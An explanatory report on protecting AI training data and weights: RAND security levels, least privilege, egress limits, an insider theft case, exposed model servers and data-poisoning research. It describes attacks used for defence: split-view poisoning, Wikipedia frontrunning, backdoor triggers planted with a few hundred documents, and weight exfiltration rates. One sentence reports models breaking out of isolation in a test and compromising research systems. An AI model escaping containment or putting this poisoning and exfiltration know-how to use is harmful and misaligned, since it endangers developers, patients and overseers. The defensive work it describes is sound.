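# Securing training data and deployed AI models: access control, hardened pipelines, secure enclaves and attestation

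## What has to be protected, and from whom

Securing an AI system means stopping people from stealing or altering its training data, its training code, or the finished model. The model is mostly a very large file of learned numbers, called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, locked rooms and software updates. Some of it is newer, because an attacker can change how a model behaves without touching its code, by slipping bad examples into its training data.

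The *MLOps pipeline* (from "machine learning operations") is the chain of tools that collects data and trains, tests, stores, deploys and monitors models. An *artifact* is any file that the pipeline produces or uses. The people who might want these artifacts range from amateurs to foreign intelligence services. Large developers take foreign espionage seriously enough to recruit from US intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

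*Theft* of a file nearly always means copying it, so the original stays in place and the owner may not notice. The step that matters is *exfiltration*, which means moving the copy out of the systems meant to hold it. *Poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, the model has a *backdoor*. *Tampering* is any unauthorised change to an artifact or to a running model.

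### One model, from collection to serving

Suppose a company trains a language model and rents it to hospitals, which use it to summarise patient letters.

The company starts by collecting web pages, licensed books, and some real patient letters that one hospital has agreed to share. A thief gains little by copying the web pages, since they are already public, but a leak of the letters would permanently expose patients' information. The web pages are easier to poison, because anyone can edit one before the company's crawler reaches it, whereas the letters arrive through a single channel that the company can watch. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers often scrape or buy their training data and so have less exclusive control over it than over the weights.

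The code also needs protection, including the scripts that clean the data, the training program, and the outside libraries that both rely on. Someone who steals it learns the methods, but tampering is worse because an altered library runs with all the permissions of the training job. It can copy the patient letters out or plant a backdoor while the logs look normal.

Theft is the main worry for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief pays only to run the model, and can do so without usage rules or monitoring. Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, and may be able to infer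 that from the weights themselves. Tampering is a separate danger because no reviewer can read through billions of numbers and spot the wrong ones.

Each hospital then gets an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the big model to the hospital's own letters. Adapters are easy to overlook. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time, has a fair chance of catching their theft. An adapter can be thousands of times smaller, so an attacker can copy it out without exceeding the cap, and it may contain traces of the letters it was trained on. An attacker can also swap one adapter for another without changing the main weights, which still pass every check.

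Keys are the smallest asset and probably the worst to lose. An attacker who steals them can decrypt the file that holds the weights, or use the company's release-signing key to pass off a tampered model as genuine.

The last things to protect are the users' prompts. In this case they are patient letters, so a stolen prompt log is a medical data breach. An attacker who alters prompts or answers in transit can cause a doctor to see the wrong dose, even if the model is sound. And if the company trains the next version on its prompt logs, every user gains a small chance to poison the training data.

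### The basic tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter, or one weight among billions, gives a completely different hash. The company can therefore record the hash of its weights when training ends and compute it again a year later to check that the weights haven't changed. If the recorded hash is stored next to the weights, an attacker who can replace both can defeat this check.

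A *digital signature* closes that gap. The release team signs the hash of the weights with a private key and publishes the matching public key. A server that receives the weights recomputes the hash and checks the signature. Without the private key, an attacker cannot make a valid signature for an altered file. The signature shows only which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, so a poisoned model signed by an honest team will still pass the check. This limit is why there is interest in *provenance*, a verifiable record of where an artifact came from and how it was made, which might list the hashes of the training data and code alongside that of the weights.

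*Encryption* scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption *at rest* protects stored data, so a thief who steals a disk can't read what is on it. Encryption *in transit* protects data moving across a network, such as between the hospital and the company. Both are routine, although some of the mathematics behind them is due for replacement. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten cryptographic systems. The agency also said that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Patient letters stay sensitive for decades, so this threat applies to data the hospital sends today.

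Data is hardest to encrypt while it is *in use*. A processor normally needs the plain numbers to multiply them, so the model's weights and the patient's letter are readable in memory while the model runs. A *secure enclave* is a hardware protection against this, an isolated area of execution that the machine's own operating system and operator should not be able to read or alter. If the company rents cloud machines, an administrator at the cloud provider with full rights over the server should still see only encrypted memory.

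Remote users and systems need a way to verify that the enclave is real and runs the right software. In *remote attestation*, the processor computes a *measurement*, a hash of the software loaded into the enclave, and signs a statement containing it. The company's key server compares the measurement with a *reference value*, the known-good hash it recorded earlier, and hands over the key to the weights only if the two match. This step is called *key release*. A modified server program produces a different measurement and gets no key. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be sound for this guarantee to hold, from the chip to the firmware to the key server. Keeping it small reduces the amount that has to be checked.

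The cheapest tool is *least privilege*, which gives each person and program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. A tester who measures how well the model summarises letters must send it prompts and read the answers, but doesn't need to open the weights file. RAND observes that most uses of weights don't require opening the file, so staff can use the weights through an interface that resists copying.

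### Governance as daily practice

At its core, governance means that the company keeps an inventory of its models, gives each one a named owner, and requires approval before anything reaches users.

An inventory entry for the hospital model would list the version, the hash, the data it was trained on, where each copy is stored, and who can access it. The last two items matter most for theft. A forgotten checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights saved during training) in a researcher's test folder is as useful to a thief as the production file. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as an attack route and estimates that a state-backed team would have a better than 80 percent chance of using it successfully. It also treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

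The owner removes access when a colleague leaves and responds when an alarm goes off. For a release, an engineer proposes a particular hash, and the owner reviews the test results and data sources before signing the hash to approve it. The approval controls what is deployed only if the serving machines refuse to load anything unsigned.

AI systems need protection throughout their life cycle. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), divides that cycle into design, development, deployment and operation, and sorts the controls into fifteen families. Eleven of the families, including access control and artifact integrity, appear at all four stages.

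### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

How much protection a developer needs depends on who might attack. Attackers are still commonly described using the terms in RAND's 2024 report, which ranks them in operational capacity (OC) classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each security level (SL) corresponds to the class that a system should withstand.

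| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | No tools in place, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months; or one employee | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider's legitimate access | SL3 |
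| OC4, standard state operation | 100 people of mixed trades, a year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 |

By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5, the highest level, requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so.

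RAND lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are everyday hacking, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software. Others involve suppliers, break-ins or bribes. A few are specific to AI, including *distillation*, in which an attacker trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Experts helped RAND score each vector for each attacker class from 1 to 5, based on the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector.

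Take bribery. An amateur with $1,000 and a few days scores 1, and so does the lone professional. With the crime syndicate the score jumps to 4, a 60 to 80 percent chance, and it stays at 4 for an ordinary state operation before reaching 5 for a top-priority one. The first score above 1 falls at OC3, so defences against bribed staff enter at SL3. RAND's list for that level indeed has an insider-threat programme, authorisation by more than one person for sensitive actions, and interfaces that make weights hard to copy. Other vectors start lower or higher:

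| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side channels (reading secrets from leaked signals such as radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
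| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

So the hospital company chooses one level based on the attacker it must withstand, rather than a separate level for each attack vector, and it must defend against everything that attacker can do. If it decides to withstand crime syndicates, it needs all of SL3, and excellent protection against hackers will not make up for ignoring bribes. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. SL1 is mostly basic security practices, such as multifactor login and access logs. SL2 keeps weights only on servers, puts all encryption keys in a key management system and brings in outside reviewers, but it does not address insiders, which RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, and enclaves where they are available.

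There is some reason to doubt the cut-off at a score of 1, because that score allows up to a 20 percent chance of success in a single operation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10 percent, which still scores 1, ten attempts give about a 65 percent chance. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the total, but its rule for placing defences does not account for this, and amateurs are the attackers who come in large numbers. The objection is weaker because a "success" here is only a step towards the weights, and because the scores are for a victim assumed to have little more than SL1 protection.

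The scores are also rough averages of opinions from interviews and workshops, not measured break-in rates. The experts, 32 of whom RAND interviewed, agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about states. RAND flagged several vectors, including social engineering and all the AI-specific ones, as liable to change very quickly. The five classes also don't cover an AI system that attacks on its own initiative, though OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models broke out of their isolation during a security test and compromised internal research systems and those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

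RAND's scale measures only resistance to weight theft. RAND deliberately left out poisoning and most questions of tampering, so a company could reach SL4 with a backdoor in its model. RAND also says its lists of measures are not a complete standard. Turning them into a standard or a legal duty is a separate task.

People still use the levels to rate companies. Faisal relays a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes this and says that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report describes a similar gap. It called state attackers with novel zero-day chains "out of scope" for the company's safeguards and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

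### Ideas are harder to lock up than files

Weights are a big file in a known place, which is a great advantage for the defender. The knowledge of how to make good weights offers no such advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to *algorithmic insights*, meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term covers better training methods and tricks for running a model cheaply, but not raw data or the weights themselves.

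Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in training methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. A stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The weights are therefore more useful to a small criminal group, while a rival state with its own data centres might prefer the method.

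An insight may be recorded in code, a slide deck and a chat message, and also be known to a dozen people. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An egress limit would not prevent such a leak. They list 44 attack vectors, and the six new ones include former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and people who look over someone's shoulder.

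The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five attacker classes as the weight security levels, and each adds to the measures of the matching weight level. They are organised around *compartmentalisation*, which means splitting knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally share knowledge only with the teams that need it. ISL3 makes the compartments formal, with access lists and codewords, and bans personal devices for AI research. ISL4 adds networks cut off from the internet, soundproofed rooms and rules on foreign travel. ISL5 forbids remote work on the protected insights, lets nobody belong to more than one of the top compartments, and includes on-site living quarters among its measures.

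The experts recognised that the upper levels would be a strange way to run a research laboratory. They broadly agreed that these levels are costly but necessary against strong attackers, and disagreed about whether the protection is worth the cost in a particular organisation. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted some of the physical measures that experts from intelligence work mostly considered essential. The scheme is a first draft, based on only twenty participants. A developer can also mix levels, for example by protecting its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2, if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

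### When the weights are already public

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and no one can protect those weights from theft. RAND says plainly that securing particular copies no longer has value once a model is public, and a developer that later changes its mind cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

An open model leaves only integrity and user data to secure. A hospital that downloads one must use hashes and signatures to check that the file is the publisher's and has not been altered, and must keep intruders from changing the model once it runs. The patient letters entered as prompts are as sensitive as they would be with a secret model. Open models can also lack oversight, according to the CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, so the hospital takes on supervision that a commercial provider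 might otherwise do.

Anything private that the hospital adds is a separate artifact and can still be stolen. If it trains its own adapter on top of a public model, that adapter is the only secret part of the system, and it may be small enough to attach to an email.

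## Limiting who and what can reach data and weights

An organisation that has grown quickly rarely has least privilege. Staff keep their old permissions when they change projects, scripts run under the personal account of whoever wrote them, and the administrator who set up the storage two years ago can still read all of it. Tightening access takes six steps, done in order because each relies on the earlier work. The example is again the company that trains a model to summarise patient letters.

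### Six steps to least privilege

The company starts by listing every person, program and machine that can read or write the weights and the patient letters. The list should record read and write access separately, because read access is enough for theft, while poisoning or tampering requires write access. Indirect access is easy to miss. Whoever can reset passwords can log in as anyone, the backup program reads every file it copies, and whoever can edit the permission list can add a name to it. Generating the list from the storage system's live settings is safest, because user groups are often nested and people lose track of who has access.

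The next step is to move all copies of the weights onto secure servers, as RAND advises. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on SL5, said that AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though this would probably become rarer. The later steps don't protect a laptop copy, because its holder can use it without anyone's permission. Encryption helps protect forgotten checkpoints, because a thief who finds one can't read it if the key exists only in one central service.

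The company then replaces standing permissions with short-lived ones. An engineer asks for access for a particular task and receives a *token*, a small piece of data that proves the permission and expires after, say, an hour. Suppose the engineer needs the weights file for two hours a month. A standing permission can be abused during all 730 hours of the month, so using tokens instead cuts the exposure by a factor of 365. This helps less if a thief who controls the engineer's account can ask for another token.

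Programs need their own identities. If a nightly data-cleaning script runs under an engineer's account, it can do everything the engineer can, its actions are logged under the engineer's name, and the script breaks when the engineer leaves. The usual fix is a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program, but many service accounts rely on a key file that never expires. Markovic (2026) reported in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that, in break-ins investigated by Google and its security firm Mandiant, thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or the token of someone's active session. Ideally, the cloud platform checks which machine and job is requesting access and issues a fresh token each time, so there is no permanent key file to steal.

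Programs that can spend money need spending caps as well as keys that expire. In one case Markovic described, an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. At a steady rate, a key that expired after one hour would still have cost the victim over $100,000.

Sensitive actions should also require a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification, and get authorisation from someone else at the time of the request. The access then times out. A thief with one stolen account would therefore also have to fool a colleague. The same rule has to cover any action that would weaken the protection, such as editing the permission list,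 turning off logs or raising an egress limit. Otherwise an administrator could remove the approval requirement and then take the weights.

Two-person approval works better against stolen accounts than against a trusted employee who gives a plausible reason for access. It also does little to stop malware on the requester's computer, which can wait for approval and then use the open session. Approvers who receive forty requests a day will probably start approving them without thinking.

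The last step removes most of those requests by having researchers work through a narrow interface, so they never copy the weights. An evaluator needs only prompts and answers, but someone who studies the numbers inside a running model needs more access. That researcher could submit code that runs next to the weights and returns a limited amount of output. If each job may return 10 MB, extracting a terabyte would take 100,000 jobs. The company still has to isolate the code from the network and monitor the total output across jobs. An insider could also use the interface for distillation, which requires separate defences.

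### Roles and attributes

Permissions can follow two kinds of rule. Under *role-based* rules, an administrator gives each role a fixed set of permissions and assigns each person or program one or more roles. Under *attribute-based* rules, the system decides each request using facts about the requester, the asset, the action and the circumstances. In this table for a small team, the middle columns show role-based permissions and the last column shows extra conditions that attribute-based rules could impose.

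| Who or what | Role | Patient letters | Weights | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Data engineer | Read and write | None | Only from a company laptop, and only while the hospital's contract is in force |
| Ben | Training engineer | None | Start training runs | Only for Ben's own project |
| Chloe | Evaluator | None | Send prompts | Only to models in testing, up to 5,000 prompts a day |
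| Dev | Release owner | None | Approve a release | Never for a model that Dev trained |
| Training job | Program | Read | Write | Only from the training cluster, during an approved run |
| Serving program | Program | None | Read | Only signed versions, from serving machines |

If a thief tricks Ana into giving up a login and tries it from another computer, the role-based rules let the thief in because data engineers can read letters. The attribute-based rules block the attempt because the computer doesn't belong to the company.

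If Chloe moves to Ana's team under role-based rules, an administrator adds the data engineer role and may well forget to remove the evaluator role, which is how people accumulate permissions. Attribute-based rules can update her access automatically if they use the staff database, but then anyone who can edit that database can grant access to patient letters.

Roles are much easier to audit than attributes. To find out who can read the weights file, an auditor looks down one column and finds only the serving program. With attributes, the answer depends on which runs are active, which versions are signed, and other conditions. Six conditions with four possible values each give 4,096 combinations, too many to test by hand.

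For a small team, the sensible arrangement is to let roles set the maximum access anyone can have and use attributes only to narrow it. The auditor's column then remains a correct upper limit even if some conditions are wrong. Anthropic includes both kinds of control in its measures, listing them as role-based access with least privilege and "context-aware access controls".

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

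An attacker who gets past these controls and takes over a machine that can read the weights still has to copy them out of the network. The time this takes is the file's size divided by the transfer rate. A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 10^12 bytes.

| Outgoing rate | Full model, 1 TB | Compressed to 500 GB | Adapter, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
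| 10 gigabits a second (1.25 GB a second) | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 1 MB a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 17 minutes |
| 100 kB a second | 116 days | 58 days | 2.8 hours |

Few security teams could notice and stop a theft that takes 13 minutes. If an egress limit stretches the theft to 116 days, they have far more time to respond, and the developer may have a better model by the time the theft is complete. But the limit only delays the theft, so it is of little use if nobody investigates a machine that has been sending data at its maximum rate for a week.

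A thief who accepts some loss of quality can round each one-byte parameter to four bits, which halves the file and the time needed to transfer it. Rounding much further damages most models, so compression is unlikely to cut the transfer from months to hours. The defender should still calculate the limit from the smallest copy worth stealing. The limit must also cover the total flow out of the protected area. If 100 machines each have their own allowance of 1 MB a second, an attacker who controls them all can move the terabyte in 2.8 hours.

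Legitimate output is harder to limit because a model has to send out answers. A popular service might produce a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, which is 4 MB a second, or a terabyte of text every 2.9 days. A 1 MB limit on the whole service would shut it down. The developer can instead put a tight limit on the machines that hold the weights and send answers through a separate gateway that accepts only text. An attacker might then try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers. Using 1 percent of the traffic, the attacker would get 40 kB a second and need 289 days to extract a terabyte.

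Releases and backups also move full copies between sites, often at high speed, so they need an exception to the rate limit. An attacker who can add a destination to that exception could quickly send a full copy there. Changes to the list of destinations are therefore a good candidate for two-person approval.

Network limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and a drive smaller than a matchbox can hold a terabyte. Defences against this kind of theft include encryption with keys stored off the disk, disabled ports, searches, and the destruction of old drives, which Anthropic includes in its physical security measures.

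Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it applied its "ASL-3" protections to the model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level in the company's safety policy, and its security measures aim to protect weights from most attackers, though not from states that specifically target the company. Of more than 100 controls, Anthropic singled out egress limits as unusually specific to weights, because they use the weights' large size to the defender's advantage. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual.

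Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and gave no rate. It expected eventually to make them low enough that it would be very hard for an attacker with deep access to its systems to get the weights out unnoticed. It also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. At the time, it claimed only that setting limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this had improved detection.

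The later assessments of Anthropic's security, in its August 2026 risk report and from the Financial Times's sources, are about which attackers the company can withstand and don't help much in judging the egress limit. To judge the limit, an outsider would need to know the rate it allows, the size of the weights and how long it typically takes to detect a theft.

### An insider who already had access

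The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee was Linwei Ding's at Google, and it did not involve weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the chips and the programs that coordinate them.

Google had many of the standard controls. According to the indictment, as reported in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, the company authenticated devices, used two-factor login, logged file transfers, and restricted the sensitive material to a subset of employees. It also ran *data loss prevention* software, which monitors data leaving a network for signs of a leak. Ding was one of the employees allowed access, so the login controls did not block him.

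A March 2024 U.S. Justice Department press release, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, alleges that Ding copied text from Google files into the Notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. The monitoring software did not detect the uploads, which allegedly began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google questioned Ding only after another upload on 2 December 2023, more than eighteen months after the first.

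Even then, Google relied on Ding's word. He told the investigator that the files were evidence of work done at Google, and on 8 December he signed a statement promising that all copies were gone. Ding downloaded the stolen material to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. TechTarget dates the resignation to 26 December, so he made the download after signing the statement. Google locked his laptop only when it learned that he had presented a start-up to investors in China. The FBI found the files in January, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

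In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, covering more than 2,000 pages. Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the thefts would. The theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus one day. Ding's lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes, according to The Wire China, and Ding is appealing.

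An egress limit would probably have made no difference. If each page took 100 kB as a PDF, 2,000 pages would come to 200 MB, which would take under four minutes to upload at a limit of 1 MB a second. Short-lived permissions might not have helped much either, because Ding could have given a good work reason for most requests. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts looks more promising, as does an alarm based on each person's total transfers over months. A document viewer that prevents copying would have stopped Ding from copying text into Notes, though a person can still photograph a screen.

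The case also shows how an attribute can be false. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. A rule that relied on badge records for an employee's location would have accepted the scan.

Anthropic's 2025 standard has a similar gap. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those without even temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, the employees who have that access or can request it. Two-person approval still hinders them, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them.

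### Models that anyone can reach

Some models have no access control at all. A model server answers requests at an *endpoint*, a network address that other programs can call. If the owner leaves the endpoint open to the internet without a login, strangers can use the model while the owner pays for the computing. Security researchers call this *LLMjacking* (LLM stands for large language model), and they also use the term for the use of stolen keys.

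*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up in the summer of 2026 to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. They wanted the model to scan the internet for targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. They gave it about 74 tools and permission to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

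The decoy recorded the instructions without running them, so they are evidence of what the attackers intended, not of a successful break-in. Zenity Labs also caught three operators using its decoys to power hacking or reverse-engineering tools between March and May 2026, and Sysdig observed an attacker doing much the same in June. All of these companies sell security products and have a reason to publicise the threat, but they recorded the traffic separately.

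The headline traffic figures need more caution, because most visitors only probe for access. Symantec's decoy received over 127,000 requests, most of them scouting for models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed configuration files. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) gives a clearer breakdown for 14 decoys. The first malicious request came within five hours, and 426,832 requests followed over four weeks. About three quarters only checked what was there, for example by asking which models were available, and only about 6 percent of the addresses asked a model to generate anything. Still, a login added a week after a server goes online would come too late to block the first malicious requests.

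The number of real servers that are open is uncertain. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan that found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, only 2 percent of which required a login. The security company Rapid7 examined 7,675 open Ollama servers in November. These numbers come from different searches, so they can't be used to infer a trend.

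Rapid7's scan is the most informative because it looked for signs of intruders on real servers. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 4,209 of them, or 54.8 percent, had such signs in their lists of models. On 3,091 servers, the lists contained odd marker entries, some with the server's own address in the name. Strangers had therefore been able to write to these servers as well as use them. If the hospital company left a server open in this way, an intruder could add an altered model that staff might use by accident.

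The remedy takes little effort. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine. Its local interface has no login, so if it is opened to the network, anyone who can reach it can use it. An owner who needs remote access can put a gateway with a login in front, though an attacker with a stolen key could still get through. According to Markovic, Google's researchers saw one group test keys found in public code repositories with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms, so it makes sense to alert on a key's first use from an unfamiliar place as well as on high volume.

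### What it costs researchers

Access controls take up researchers' time. If 30 researchers each make four requests a day and wait ten minutes for each approval, the laboratory loses 20 working hours a day. Delays can also weaken security. Markovic's list of targets for the attack tool includes hastily deployed internal test systems, and a researcher who can't get access to the official model quickly has a good reason to set one up.

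The laboratories have mainly responded by putting the strictest rules on the weights file, which few people need to open, and lighter rules on ordinary code. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, and uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. It said these measures did not significantly slow its engineers, but published no measurements. It also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as something to reduce, which suggests some work did not fit the rules. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range its policy anticipated.

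This approach works less well for research ideas, which many people need every day. Thiergart thinks that splitting up knowledge, as US intelligence programmes do, would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Government security clearances are too slow for the industry, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers want to move to a remote data centre. RAND's scheme for protecting insights relies on splitting up knowledge in this way, so its upper levels would be much harder to adopt than a vault for weights.

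Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The disputed December 2026 rating put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If both are roughly right, the leading laboratories have moved up by less than one level in a year and a half.

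## Keeping training data free of poisoning

Access controls can stop an intruder from editing the training data, but they can't stop someone from poisoning a web page before the company's crawler copies it. The company can detect changes made after collection by comparing the data with a record made at the time, but data that was already poisoned will match that record.

A company that trains its own models can work on both problems in seven steps:

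1. Record each document's source, the date, and the program that fetched it.
2. Freeze a snapshot. Training reads only from this fixed copy, and any correction goes into a new version.
3. Hash every document, then hash the list of hashes. If anyone changes, adds or removes a document, the final hash changes and the list shows where.
4. Restrict writing. Only the collection program can add documents, nobody can overwrite them, and a different administrator controls the hashes.
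5. Filter out documents that look malicious. (Malicious code inside dataset files needs separate checks in the pipeline.)
6. Test the trained model for backdoors.
7. Keep the snapshot, the source records, the training code and some early checkpoints, so that retraining without a suspect source stays possible.

The snapshot, hashes and write restrictions protect against changes made after collection. Filtering and testing are meant to catch data that was already poisoned when collected, but they are much less reliable.

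The NSA recommends many of the same measures in *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want an append-only record in which each person who revises the data signs the revision. They also recommend that the training program verify the database before every run, and that the company abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

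### The 2023 attacks and their fixes

For years, researchers studying poisoning had assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to do this.

The first attack relies on many image datasets being only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user of such a list downloads the images themselves, perhaps years after it was published, when some of the domains have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images each. They called the attack *split-view poisoning*. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images made a model trained on it misclassify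 a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

The second, *frontrunning*, targets Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of itself twice a month. The copying program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article, and vandalise the article just before. Editors will probably undo the damage, but it will remain in the published copy. Without accounting for bans and limits on editing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They did not test this by editing Wikipedia. They found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning on the datasets they checked.

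Six of the ten datasets the researchers studied have adopted the fix for split-view poisoning and now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but its weakness is that users have to switch it on. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles into snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot back while editors undo vandalism. Wikipedia's operators acknowledged the problem, but the researchers reported no change to the snapshots. The NSA was still recommending both measures two years later.

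Hash checks also throw away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded 62 percent of the images still available, probably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A company that keeps its own frozen copy avoids this loss. Neither approach helps with a general crawl of the web, where no trusted original exists for comparison.

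### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Researchers had usually described the attacker's task this way until 2025. The assumption implied that large models were fairly safe, because 0.1 percent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

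The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

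Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by comparing the *perplexity* of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

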